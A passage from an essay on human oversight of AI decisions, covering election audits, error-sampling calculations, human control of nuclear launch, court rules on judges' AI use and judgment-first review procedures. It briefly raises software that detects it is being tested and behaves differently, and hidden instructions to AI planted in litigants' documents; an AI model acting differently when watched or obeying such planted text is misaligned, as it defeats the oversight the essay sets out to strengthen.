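Rivest also doubts that test runs can replace checks on the real election, because malicious code might receive a signal that it is being tested. An institution can avoid this problem by sampling real decisions and choosing them only after the AI has given its advice. It should also be able to correct any errors it finds. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can correct a detected error without rerunning the election, and weakly so if they can only detect it. To meet the strong standard, an agency must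 keep files complete enough to redo every affected case.

Software independence makes a check possible, but people still have to carry it out. In a risk-limiting audit, they inspect a random sample of paper ballots and keep going until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains that auditors examine more ballots when the evidence is weaker. *Auditing Elections* defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. With a 5% limit, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, whose result replaces the announced one.

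Suppose the announced winner of a two-candidate race has 60% of the vote. In one simple version of the audit, the auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5) for each randomly drawn ballot that favors the announced winner and by 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5) for each that favors the other candidate. They stop if the score reaches 20. If the race was really a tie, the score doesn't grow on average, because the mean of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. A score that starts at 1, never falls below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance is even smaller if the announced winner actually lost.

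When the announced result is right and the margin is wide, auditors need about 150 ballots on average, even with millions of voters. If the winner has only 52% of the vote, they need about 3,800. A fixed quota doesn't change with the margin. In *What's an RLA?*, Lindeman cites California's rule that officials hand-count 1% of precincts, and asks what makes a sample "large enough". Rivest accepts a smaller audit when the margin is large, but thinks "no audit" should never be an option.

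As in these audits, an institution can set the sample size by the error it needs to rule out and commit in advance to a wider review if the sample goes badly. The comparison is limited because each wrongly stopped benefit hurts someone, while a few miscounted ballots do no harm if the right candidate still wins.

### How many cases to sample

If a share p of decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, the institution needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

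n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, n is 298.1, so the sample needs 299 cases. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of the errors they see, the rate of recognised errors is 0.6% and the sample grows to 498. Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answers. The formula assumes a large pool of decisions. For a pool of only 1,000 decisions with ten errors, 258 cases are enough.

A sample can contain no errors even when errors exist. At a true error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 299 will contain none about 74% of the time. When errors are this rare, most alarms may also be false, so someone has to check whether each one is real before the institution blames the tool.

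At the benefits agency, reviewing a sample can be worth the cost even when reviewing every case is not. Suppose the agency's tool applies a rule wrongly and gets 1% of the 40,000 renewals wrong, at a loss of $2,000 each. A short review costs $40, catches 60% of errors, and raises false alarms in 5% of cases at $20 each. Reviewing one case therefore prevents an average of $12 in losses but costs $41 including false alarms, a net loss of $29. Reviewing every case would lose the agency $1.16 million a year. A sample of 498 cases costs about $20,000. If the agency draws it from the first half of the year, finds the fault and corrects the tool, it avoids about $400,000 of losses in the second half. The sample is worth its cost even if the chance of such a fault in a given year is only 6%.

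A single random sample of all cases may miss a fault confined to a small group. If 2% of claimants write in a language the tool handles badly, a sample of 498 will include only about ten of them. The agency should draw a separate sample from any group where it has reason to expect faults.

Nearly all the benefit in this example comes from repairing the tool. The sample itself catches about three of the year's 400 wrong renewals. That may be acceptable for losses the agency can make good, but it does not protect a person who suffers an irreversible one. Sampling fails altogether for a one-off decision, because there is no series of cases to estimate an error rate from and no later case to benefit from the repair. The institution can still sample the evidence behind such a decision. For example, the approval of an AI model may rest on thousands of test transcripts, and people can read a random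 selection of them without AI.

### Nuclear launch: a decision reserved for people

Neither sampling nor the value test works for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A mistaken launch and a failure to answer a real attack could each be catastrophic, and nobody can estimate how likely an AI or a person is to make either mistake. The harm is irreversible, so a check afterwards would come too late. These are reasons to reserve the decision entirely for people, however accurate AI becomes.

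On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). But the statement in the American readout is a single sentence that doesn't define control or provide any way to verify it.

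The US statute is also weak. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense law, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". This is a statement of policy, not a ban. The principle also applies only to carrying out the decision, so it leaves open how much AI may shape the advice the president acts on.

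Both commitments outlasted the Biden administration, at least in words. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, reports that the Trump administration promised in May to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when informing and executing the president's decision. China said in a November 2025 white paper that people must bear ultimate responsibility for weapons systems and keep them under human control. Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made broadly similar statements.

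What they have promised is less clear. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon can engage only targets that person has selected and authorised, and "on the loop" if they can only step in to stop it. "Human control" might mean either. The Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), had reported the same confusion over terms.

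In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he didn't mention nuclear weapons, and "involved" is a weaker word than "control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

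The United States, China and Russia also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks that month, but EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) reports no new arms-control agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, concludes that governments find it easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

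Congress has come closer to a real prohibition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The bill would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, and the House committee's version was less specific (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

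Even an absolute ban on AI making launch decisions would not guarantee unassisted judgment, because a president could give the order personally after an AI had interpreted the warning data and drawn up the options. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI tools may distort the information leaders receive and the choices they consider. He expects AI to leave commanders less time to think and to give them options that omit more creative solutions, when stress makes them more likely to trust the AI's advice.

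Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because it comes with no agreed definitions, rules or way to hold governments accountable. He wants a binding agreement on human control, regular reports on nuclear forces' AI tools, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" that block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation. He also urges governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This last proposal may protect human judgment the most, because a leader with only a few minutes to decide has little chance to check an AI's warning against evidence the AI has not processed.

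## Writing a rule that keeps AI out of deliberation

Most court rules on AI have the same gap as the promises about nuclear launch. They stop AI from deciding a case, but not from influencing how the judge thinks about it. Suppose a judge asks an AI which of two witnesses is more credible, considers the answer and agrees with it. The judge still made the decision, so this doesn't break a ban on AI decisions, but the judge had help from AI in making it. A rule meant to keep AI out of deliberation needs to prohibit judges from asking AI such questions in the first place.

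The English judiciary's position is of the weaker kind. In October 2026 it announced that AI would "support but not replace judicial decision-making" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. But a judge could read an AI's analysis, adopt it after some thought, and arguably still comply. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that English courts have already piloted AI for summaries, chronologies and document analysis. The judges' older guidance, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), advises against using AI for legal analysis, but its reason is that public chatbots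 don't do it convincingly, which becomes a weaker reason as models improve.

India's Supreme Court published draft regulations in June 2026 that mix the two approaches. *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* (Bakshi, 2026) lists legal research and document summaries among the permitted uses, most of which need prior approval. But the draft absolutely bars AI from assessing a witness's credibility or a defendant's flight risk or eligibility for bail, even to advise a judge.

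Quebec's courts went furthest. In September 2026, the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts announced joint guidelines that advise judges to keep generative AI out of legal reasoning altogether. Their chief judges said in the press release, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), that generative AI could not do the work of judging "even in part".

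| | Quebec | India (draft) | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Only to find things in documents the judge specifies | Yes, usually with approval | Not recommended |
| Summaries | Descriptive only | Yes, usually with approval | Yes, but judges must read the documents |
| Credibility of witnesses | No | No | AI may not displace the judge's assessment |
| Checking AI output | Always | Always, unless an officer records reasons for not doing so | Always |

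### Who the rule binds, and when

The Quebec guidelines apply only to judges, so a clerk who writes a memo with AI can pass the AI's analysis to a judge who has never used the tool. The English guidance also covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. In a survey of Canadian courts, only three reported rules on how law clerks may use generative AI, while 21 had guidelines for lawyers and litigants (Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*). In the United States, the rules often depend on the individual judge. Of 112 federal judges surveyed, 20% formally prohibit AI in their chambers and about a third permit or encourage it (Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*).

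A rule can also bind lawyers, as an order by a federal judge in Illinois did on November 30, 2026. India's draft would require lawyers to declare any AI they used in preparing a filing. England's Civil Justice Council recommended in October that witness statements and expert reports carry a similar declaration, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Such rules govern what reaches the judge but not how the judge reads it.

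Such rules still leave AI-written arguments in the file, but these threaten deliberation less than an AI summary that a judge reads in private, because the other side can answer them. The Quebec courts apply the same principle when they advise judges not to use AI to look for outside information that could influence a decision and that the parties have had no chance to debate.

The drafter also has to choose when the ban starts. Deliberation formally begins after the hearing, but a judge who read an AI summary beforehand will still have it in mind while deliberating. If the summary left out an awkward date, the judge may never have asked the witness about it, and a ban that starts after the hearing is too late to prevent that.

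American judges who adopted AI early told researchers that they had tried drafting opinions with it, but only after deciding the case independently (Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*). This order protects the verdict from the AI's influence, but it can leave a mistaken verdict in place. A judge who has to write out the reasons may discover that they don't support the result. An AI told to justify the result will probably produce an argument for it, so the judge loses a chance to notice the mistake. This is a good argument for Quebec's advice against drafting reasons with AI, even after the judge has reached a verdict.

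### Which tools, and for what reason

Quebec's guidelines cover generative AI, which includes chatbots and some transcription and translation software. They do not obviously cover a statistical risk score such as COMPAS, although a score may influence a criminal sentence more than any chatbot would. India's draft bars risk scores by name, but its declaration rule for lawyers is too broad because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of software. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* points out that lawyers can't tell whether they must declare a grammar suggestion in their word processor.

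Listing the tools people may use avoids some of these problems. English judges may use only approved AI tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. A list needs regular maintenance, because a supplier can add an AI feature to an approved product at any time.

The rule's scope should depend on its purpose. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, bars its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. It does this to protect confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes an application into an outside tool discloses it to people who never promised to keep it secret. That reason does not apply to a model running on the reviewer's own computer, though it could shape the reviewer's opinion just as much.

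Quebec's courts give both reasons. They advise judges not to enter draft judgments, notes on current cases or legally protected information into an AI tool, and they stress that no court yet has a secure, authorised tool of its own. A secure tool would remove much of the case for those limits, but not the case against using AI in legal reasoning, which rests on the view that judging is a human act. A drafter should give the reason for each prohibition separately, or people may assume that the whole rule lapses when the institution buys a secure system.

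### How Quebec's guidelines draw the line

The ten-page text, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, advises judges not to use generative AI for:

- substantive legal reasoning;
- analysing or characterising the facts;
- assessing evidence or credibility;
- determining the outcome;
- drafting any part of the reasons or the order.

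Judges may consider using AI for some secondary tasks. It can correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, except draft judgments. It can do administrative work, put facts the judge has already identified in chronological order, and find information in a specified document. It can also summarise testimony or a document if the summary is "strictly descriptive". The judge must check everything against the source.

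The permission for summaries depends on a distinction between descriptive and normative selection. Descriptive selection reports what someone said, and in what order, in a way the judge can verify. Normative selection determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do that. The distinction works for search, because an AI can find every mention of a lease in an exhibit without saying which mentions matter. It works badly for summaries, since an AI can't cut 300 pages of testimony to three without some view of what matters.

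The guidelines add a test for unclear cases. A judge must not use AI if doing so has the purpose or effect of determining the legal outcome, assessing credibility, interpreting disputed facts or their relevance, or formulating the reasons.

Judges can apply the purpose test because they know why they opened the tool. The effect test catches more but is harder to apply. Suppose a judge asks for a neutral summary of a witness's evidence, the summary leaves out a contradiction between the morning's testimony and the afternoon's, and the judge believes the witness. The judge's purpose was innocent, but the summary helped settle a question of credibility. The judge could not have known this beforehand and may never find out. An appeal court with both the transcript and the summary could apply the effect test, but a judge deciding whether to use the tool needs a list of the tasks the rule covers.

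Under the guidelines, judges should abstain when in doubt. The guidelines end with an optional eight-step checklist, and at most steps the courts advise against the use if the answer is "uncertain". The guidelines' general principle concerns activities that "directly" touch the power to decide, but the checklist also covers tasks that do so "indirectly". Another item is whether the judge formulated an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it, which is close to a judgment-first procedure. However, the courts state that the checklist has no normative force.

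### What the Quebec pilot shows about influence

Before the four courts issued their guidelines, one of them tried building the limits into the software instead. Twenty-two volunteer judges used nine specialised AI tools for 98 days between December 2025 and March 2026. One tool revised texts, one translated, and others found passages in particular statutes. The court set the tools to refuse requests to help with a decision, draft a judgment, interpret a legal text or summarise a long one, and the tools could not search the web.

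A technical limit has an advantage over a written one because a tired judge can't forget it. But the Superior Court of Québec acknowledged in its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) that such settings do not stop a determined user. They also have no effect on other chatbots, which the court could only discourage judges from using (see its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025)). The pilot was stricter about summaries than the later guidelines, yet six of the 19 judges who answered the final survey had used the tools to summarise texts or documents, perhaps short ones.

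The court found it reassuring that no judge reported AI influencing a decision. In the survey, 16 of the 19 also agreed that the tools had been useful without undermining their autonomy or judgment. These answers are weak evidence that the tools had no influence, because the judges may not have noticed it. People who adopt a machine's error usually think the conclusion is their own, and a judge cannot know what the decision would have been without the tool.

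In the court's own tests, the tool that corrected legal citations invented an author's first name, yet about 91% of judges' ratings of it were positive. The court suggested that users "may not notice edge cases".

The survey was also small, with 19 of the 22 judges responding. Even if one judge in ten had been influenced, and every such judge would have noticed and reported it, a random group of 19 would include none of them about 14% of the time (0.9^19). The judges were volunteers and probably keener on the technology than their colleagues. None of the 14 statements they rated directly addressed whether AI had influenced a decision, so the finding may mean only that nobody brought it up. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because the participants needed so much support.

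The results are also weak evidence about general chatbots, since more than half of the 893 sessions were with the tool for revising texts. A court could test whether AI influences verdicts without asking judges if it had influenced them. It could give them all the same mock case, add an AI summary slanted towards one party for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' verdicts.

### Checking the output instead of banning the tool

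All three systems require judges to check what AI gives them. Checking is less burdensome than abstaining, and it works well against invented cases. In March 2026, La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited decisions that did not exist, raising suspicion that a judge had used AI (CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026)). Looking up the citations would have revealed the problem.

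A judge can confirm every sentence of a summary and still not notice what it omits. The English guidance addresses this by requiring judges to read the underlying documents, but it doesn't require them to do so before reading the summary, so the summary may still steer what they look for.

India's draft regulation lets an officer skip the required verification for reasons recorded in writing, and it treats certified administrative tools as compliant as a class (IndiaLaw's *Human Primacy in the Age of Algorithms*). The provision for administrative tools seems sensible, since nobody needs to verify every hearing time in a court calendar. But the exception for written reasons could undo the rule, because an officer with 60 files to get through might write "lack of time" on each of them and still comply.

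A written reason for an exception to the rule is useful if someone reads it. A court that allows such exceptions should list the acceptable reasons, exclude time pressure from them, and publish how often officers use the exceptions. It should allow no exception for material on the merits of a case, where an unchecked error does the most harm.

India's regulations were still a draft on 15 July 2026, when the extended consultation was due to close. If the court adopts them, they will take effect only on dates that the Chief Justice of India sets for the Supreme Court and each High Court's chief justice sets for the courts below (Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence In Courts, 2026* (2026)).

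### What happens after a breach

Quebec's guidelines are recommendations and set no penalty. Judges remain fully responsible for their decisions and can't blame an error on the tool. India's draft also rules out that excuse, and it adds that a person harmed by a prohibited use of AI may ask the court where it happened for relief. This remedy would not obviously help someone harmed by a permitted use, such as an authorised summary that left out their best evidence.

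A court can also annul the decision, as happened to a Quebec arbitration award in April 2026. Annulment gives the losing side a fresh hearing, but the winner, who may have done nothing wrong, must pay for a second round too. It also requires someone to discover that AI was used. English judges have no general duty to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a party may never learn that AI was involved unless it left an obvious trace, such as an invented case. Annulment does little to protect deliberation if it catches only obvious mistakes, because people are less likely to suspect AI reasoning the more persuasive it is.

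The rule should therefore require people to disclose their own breaches. Finding undisclosed breaches is a separate problem, both for courts and for the machine-learning conference ICML, which has its own no-AI rule for reviewing.

### Do prohibitions teach anyone to use AI well?

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make legal rules easier to use, agrees with the substance of Quebec's guidelines but thinks they fail as guidance. In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), he calls them a list of prohibitions and risks that leaves judges either to avoid AI whenever they are unsure or to conclude that no use of it can comply.

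He is largely right about the permitted uses. A judge may have AI prepare a chronology from facts the judge has identified, but may not give it notes on a current case, which is where those facts would usually be. A judge may ask for a summary of testimony, but the courts advise against submitting recordings until they have evaluated a tool for the purpose. Judges need to check documents from the parties for hidden instructions to the AI before using them, and Shniger notes that the guidelines don't explain how. Even according to the checklist, very little material connected with deliberation is free of these restrictions. During the pilot, judges found it useful to have AI transcribe their handwritten notes, but the guidelines would now discourage this for notes on a current case.

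His objection has less force against a rule that openly aims at unassisted judgment, because such a rule is meant to make judges abstain from using AI. The problem with Quebec's text is that it grants permissions that judges can hardly use.

Shniger also complains that judges lose AI's help in finding inconsistencies. The loss is real, since an AI may well notice a contradiction on page 240 that a tired reader misses. But a list of contradictions in one witness's evidence is already a partial assessment of credibility, especially if the AI has examined the other side's witness less closely. A court that wants this help could allow it after the judge has recorded a provisional view.

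Training probably belongs outside the rule. The Quebec courts promise regular training, but judges don't have to complete it before using a tool. In the pilot, participants met every week to see demonstrations, discuss risks and compare experiences, and useful practices spread among the judges. A court could use similar meetings to teach judges when not to use AI, for example by having them sort 20 realistic requests into allowed and forbidden and then discuss the ones they disagreed on.

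### A model clause

The following clause is for a court or tribunal that wants AI-free deliberation in a defined class of cases:

> From receiving the file until signing the decision, no panel member, clerk or assistant may use generative AI or a predictive score to search, summarise, analyse or discuss the case, or to draft or edit any part of the decision. They may use a spell-checker, the court's own speech-to-text software and the legal database with its AI features switched off, and may read AI-written material that a party has filed. Anyone unsure whether a use is allowed needs the registrar's written permission first. Anyone who breaks the rule must tell the registrar within one working day, and the registrar must tell the parties. Anyone who has seen forbidden output on the merits must leave the case unless the parties agree otherwise. The court will not discipline anyone for an accidental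 breach that they report on time.

"From receiving the file" covers reading before the hearing. A court that can't manage this could start the ban when the hearing closes, but it should then give the parties any AI summary the panel has read, so that they can correct it. "Until signing the decision" prevents a judge from deciding the outcome without AI and then having AI write the reasons.

Including "clerk or assistant" stops AI advice from reaching the judge through a memo. The clause does not cover advocates, who fall under a separate rule because the other side can answer what they file. The term "predictive score" covers tools like COMPAS, which a ban on generative AI might miss.

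The verbs name tasks, so nobody has to predict how a tool will affect their thinking. "Discuss" rules out using a chatbot as a sounding board, even if the judge asks it only for objections. The rule includes "edit" because rewriting a sentence can change how certain a finding sounds. It allows speech-to-text, even if the software runs on a generative model, because it records the judge's own words and some judges with disabilities need it.

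People who are unsure can get a written answer from the registrar, which is better than abstaining permanently. If the court publishes these answers without case details, they also serve as worked examples, which are part of what Shniger found missing in Quebec.

Telling the parties about a breach lets them decide whether to object. The duty to leave the case applies to anyone who has seen the output, because replacing only the clerk who produced it would not help if the judge had already read it. The phrase "on the merits" excludes using AI to arrange a hearing date.

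The last sentence protects a judge who comes across an AI-written search result by accident, because someone who expects to be punished for that will probably keep quiet about it.

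## Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

A court that adopts the model clause doesn't use generative AI until the judge has signed the decision. Many institutions won't accept that, since people are on average more accurate with AI than without it. A judgment-first procedure lets them use the AI and still collect an independent opinion, because the overseer gives a verdict on every case before seeing the AI's answer and another one after.

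### The procedure

The overseer, or the software, takes six steps in each case:

1. Read the case in the original documents, without AI summaries.
2. Record a verdict, a confidence level and the main reason.
3. Lock the record, so that nobody can edit it.
4. Reveal the AI's answer.
5. Revise the verdict if the answer warrants it.
6. Log why the verdict changed or stayed the same.

Suppose a benefits officer has to decide whether a claimant hid income. She reads the bank statements and the claimant's letter, and records "no fraud, 70% sure, the payments match the family loan in the letter". The AI then answers that there was fraud, because the payments began two months before the loan. She confirms the dates, changes her verdict and records the dates as her reason. The log now shows which fact the AI contributed, and a colleague can check it against the bank statements.

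The form should accept "undecided" as a first verdict. Otherwise, an undecided overseer will have to record a guess, and the log will show it as a judgment. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35% of the time when they had no AI advice and about 1% when they had it. Offering them money for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%.

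The AI must not see the overseer's verdict either. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave clinicians a chatbot based on GPT-4 that was instructed to ignore any answer the clinician had already entered. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI went first. Such agreement is weak evidence that the clinician is right. An institution can avoid this problem by having the AI answer from the file alone, before the overseer opens the case.

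Keeping a verdict should take as much effort as changing it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Everyone saw the AI's figure alongside the table, so the study tested the effect of extra work, not of judging first. A random half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, including fewer correct ones, so they let more errors through but their overall accuracy was no worse.

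Requiring overseers to log a reason only when they change a verdict will probably discourage good and bad changes alike. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on AI writing suggestions, used a fairer design in which students had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. One short reason is probably enough. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of critical question on people reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks, and found that asking both kinds may work no better than asking one, and may even work worse.

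### Anchoring and what the lock prevents

Anchoring is the tendency to be pulled towards the first answer one sees. It can affect even people who reject that answer. An officer who would have put a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 40% may see an AI's estimate of 80%, decide it is much too high, and settle on 60%.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Because officials never record their own view first, nobody can tell whether the tool's assessment anchors them or whether they agree with it because they have no better information.

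An institution that has both verdicts can measure the pull. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees the AI's figure of 50%, and changes the estimate to 40%. The pathologist has moved half of the way to the AI's figure, so the AI's weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51 among pathology experts, and apparently a higher one under time pressure. A weight near 0.5 isn't necessarily a mistake, because the average of two equally good estimates is usually better than either. But it is worrying that the experts moved towards the AI's figure whether it was better or worse than their own.

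*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) isolates the influence of an AI's yes/no answer on veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold hardly differ, so if radiologists report findings suddenly more often at the threshold, the increase must be largely due to the flag. Reporting rose there by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, and by 11 points among those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing them.

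The lock keeps the AI's answer on a case from shaping the overseer's first verdict. It also stops her from rewriting that verdict afterwards. Otherwise, she might see a contrary answer, edit her entry to match, and believe that this was what she had meant. But the AI's answer can still influence the final verdict, as the pathologists' estimates show.

### Linear sequential unmasking in forensic science

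Forensic laboratories have probably used this kind of procedure longer than any other institution. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. A computer search had put Mayfield's print on a list of 20 candidates. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that after the examiners noticed some real similarities, they began to see features in the blurred print from the bag that were present only in Mayfield's. The FBI then required its examiners to document what they saw in a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's.

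Linear sequential unmasking applies the same rule to other kinds of comparison. A group of DNA experts proposed sequential unmasking in 2008, and the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues developed the linear version in 2015. The examiner describes the trace and records how sure they are of each feature before seeing the suspect's sample. They may then revise the description only within limits, and they must document each change. Blind verification is a separate procedure in which a second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first one's conclusion.

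The comparison with AI is imperfect. A fingerprint examiner can't reach a verdict until they see the suspect's print, so the procedure protects their description of the evidence. An AI's answer is only an opinion on evidence the overseer already has. Overseers could still use the idea by recording what they noticed in the file as well as what they concluded. If the AI later flags a payment as suspicious, the record will show whether the officer had noticed it on her own.

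Support for the forensic practice comes mainly from known errors, such as the misidentification of Mayfield, and from experiments in which irrelevant information swayed examiners. There is much less direct evidence that laboratories make fewer mistakes after adopting it.

### Does judging first lead to better decisions?

Researchers have compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with seeing the answer first in several settings. Agudo and colleagues asked lay people to judge criminal cases. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked lay people to make meals healthier. Fogliato and colleagues tested radiologists, and Everett and colleagues tested clinicians diagnosing written cases. None of these experiments found that judging first made people's final answers, given after seeing the AI's, significantly more accurate overall.

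| Experiment | Measure | AI's answer first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Right on the case with wrong advice | 34% | 43% |
| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | Right on all three cases with wrong advice | 30% | 31% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Best change to the meal | 35% | 33% (pooled with two other designs) |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Findings judged correctly | 91% | 90% |
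| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic score | 85% | 82% |

The people in Agudo and colleagues' experiments judged well until they saw wrong advice. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI contradicted the statements in one of the cases. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. After the first group saw the assessment, only 43% of them gave the right answer. Only 10 of the 74 people in that group adopted the AI's verdict, so another 32 must have ended up at "medium", the only remaining option. Evidently, wrong advice can lead people to abandon a correct judgment even when they don't adopt the advice.

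The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result on a finer scale. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen the AI's assessment.

Agudo and colleagues conclude that a third party, such as an auditor or a committee, should settle disagreements between the person and the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also favours keeping human and AI judgments separate. It tested a method in which a person and an AI decide independently and a person, uninfluenced by the AI, approves the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this method was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin flip. This evidence suggests that a locked first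 verdict is more useful to an institution than the revised one.

Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its answer. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time helped them. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

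When the AI was wrong, people using these three designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once. People with no AI did better still, at 49%. The researchers found no significant differences among the three designs and reported them together, so it is unclear how much judging first contributed.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. On questions where the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a staff survey is a poor way to evaluate this procedure. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised the share of best answers to those questions from 2% to 11%, but other people made no significant gain. The people who gained most also liked the designs less. Attitudes also mattered in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where people sceptical of AI caught more of its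 errors.

Expertise did not change the overall result. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with a tool that was right 94% of the time. Those who judged first agreed with the tool on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the others, but they rejected good advice as well as bad. On the findings that experts are most likely to agree on, the radiologists who judged first seemed to do a little better when the tool was wrong (66% correct, compared with 62%) and a little worse when it was right (94%, compared with 96%). Only eight radiologists judged first, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit or loss.

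Everett and colleagues' trial is the best evidence that judging first can make decisions worse. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own, on up to six written cases in an hour. The group that saw the AI's answer first scored three points higher overall, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But it scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect a patient (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored higher than either group, at 87% or 90% depending on the calculation, although these differences were not significant. Clinicians may have done better the more closely they followed the AI.

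Judging first took little extra time. Radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. Clinicians who judged first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds (15%) when the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions.

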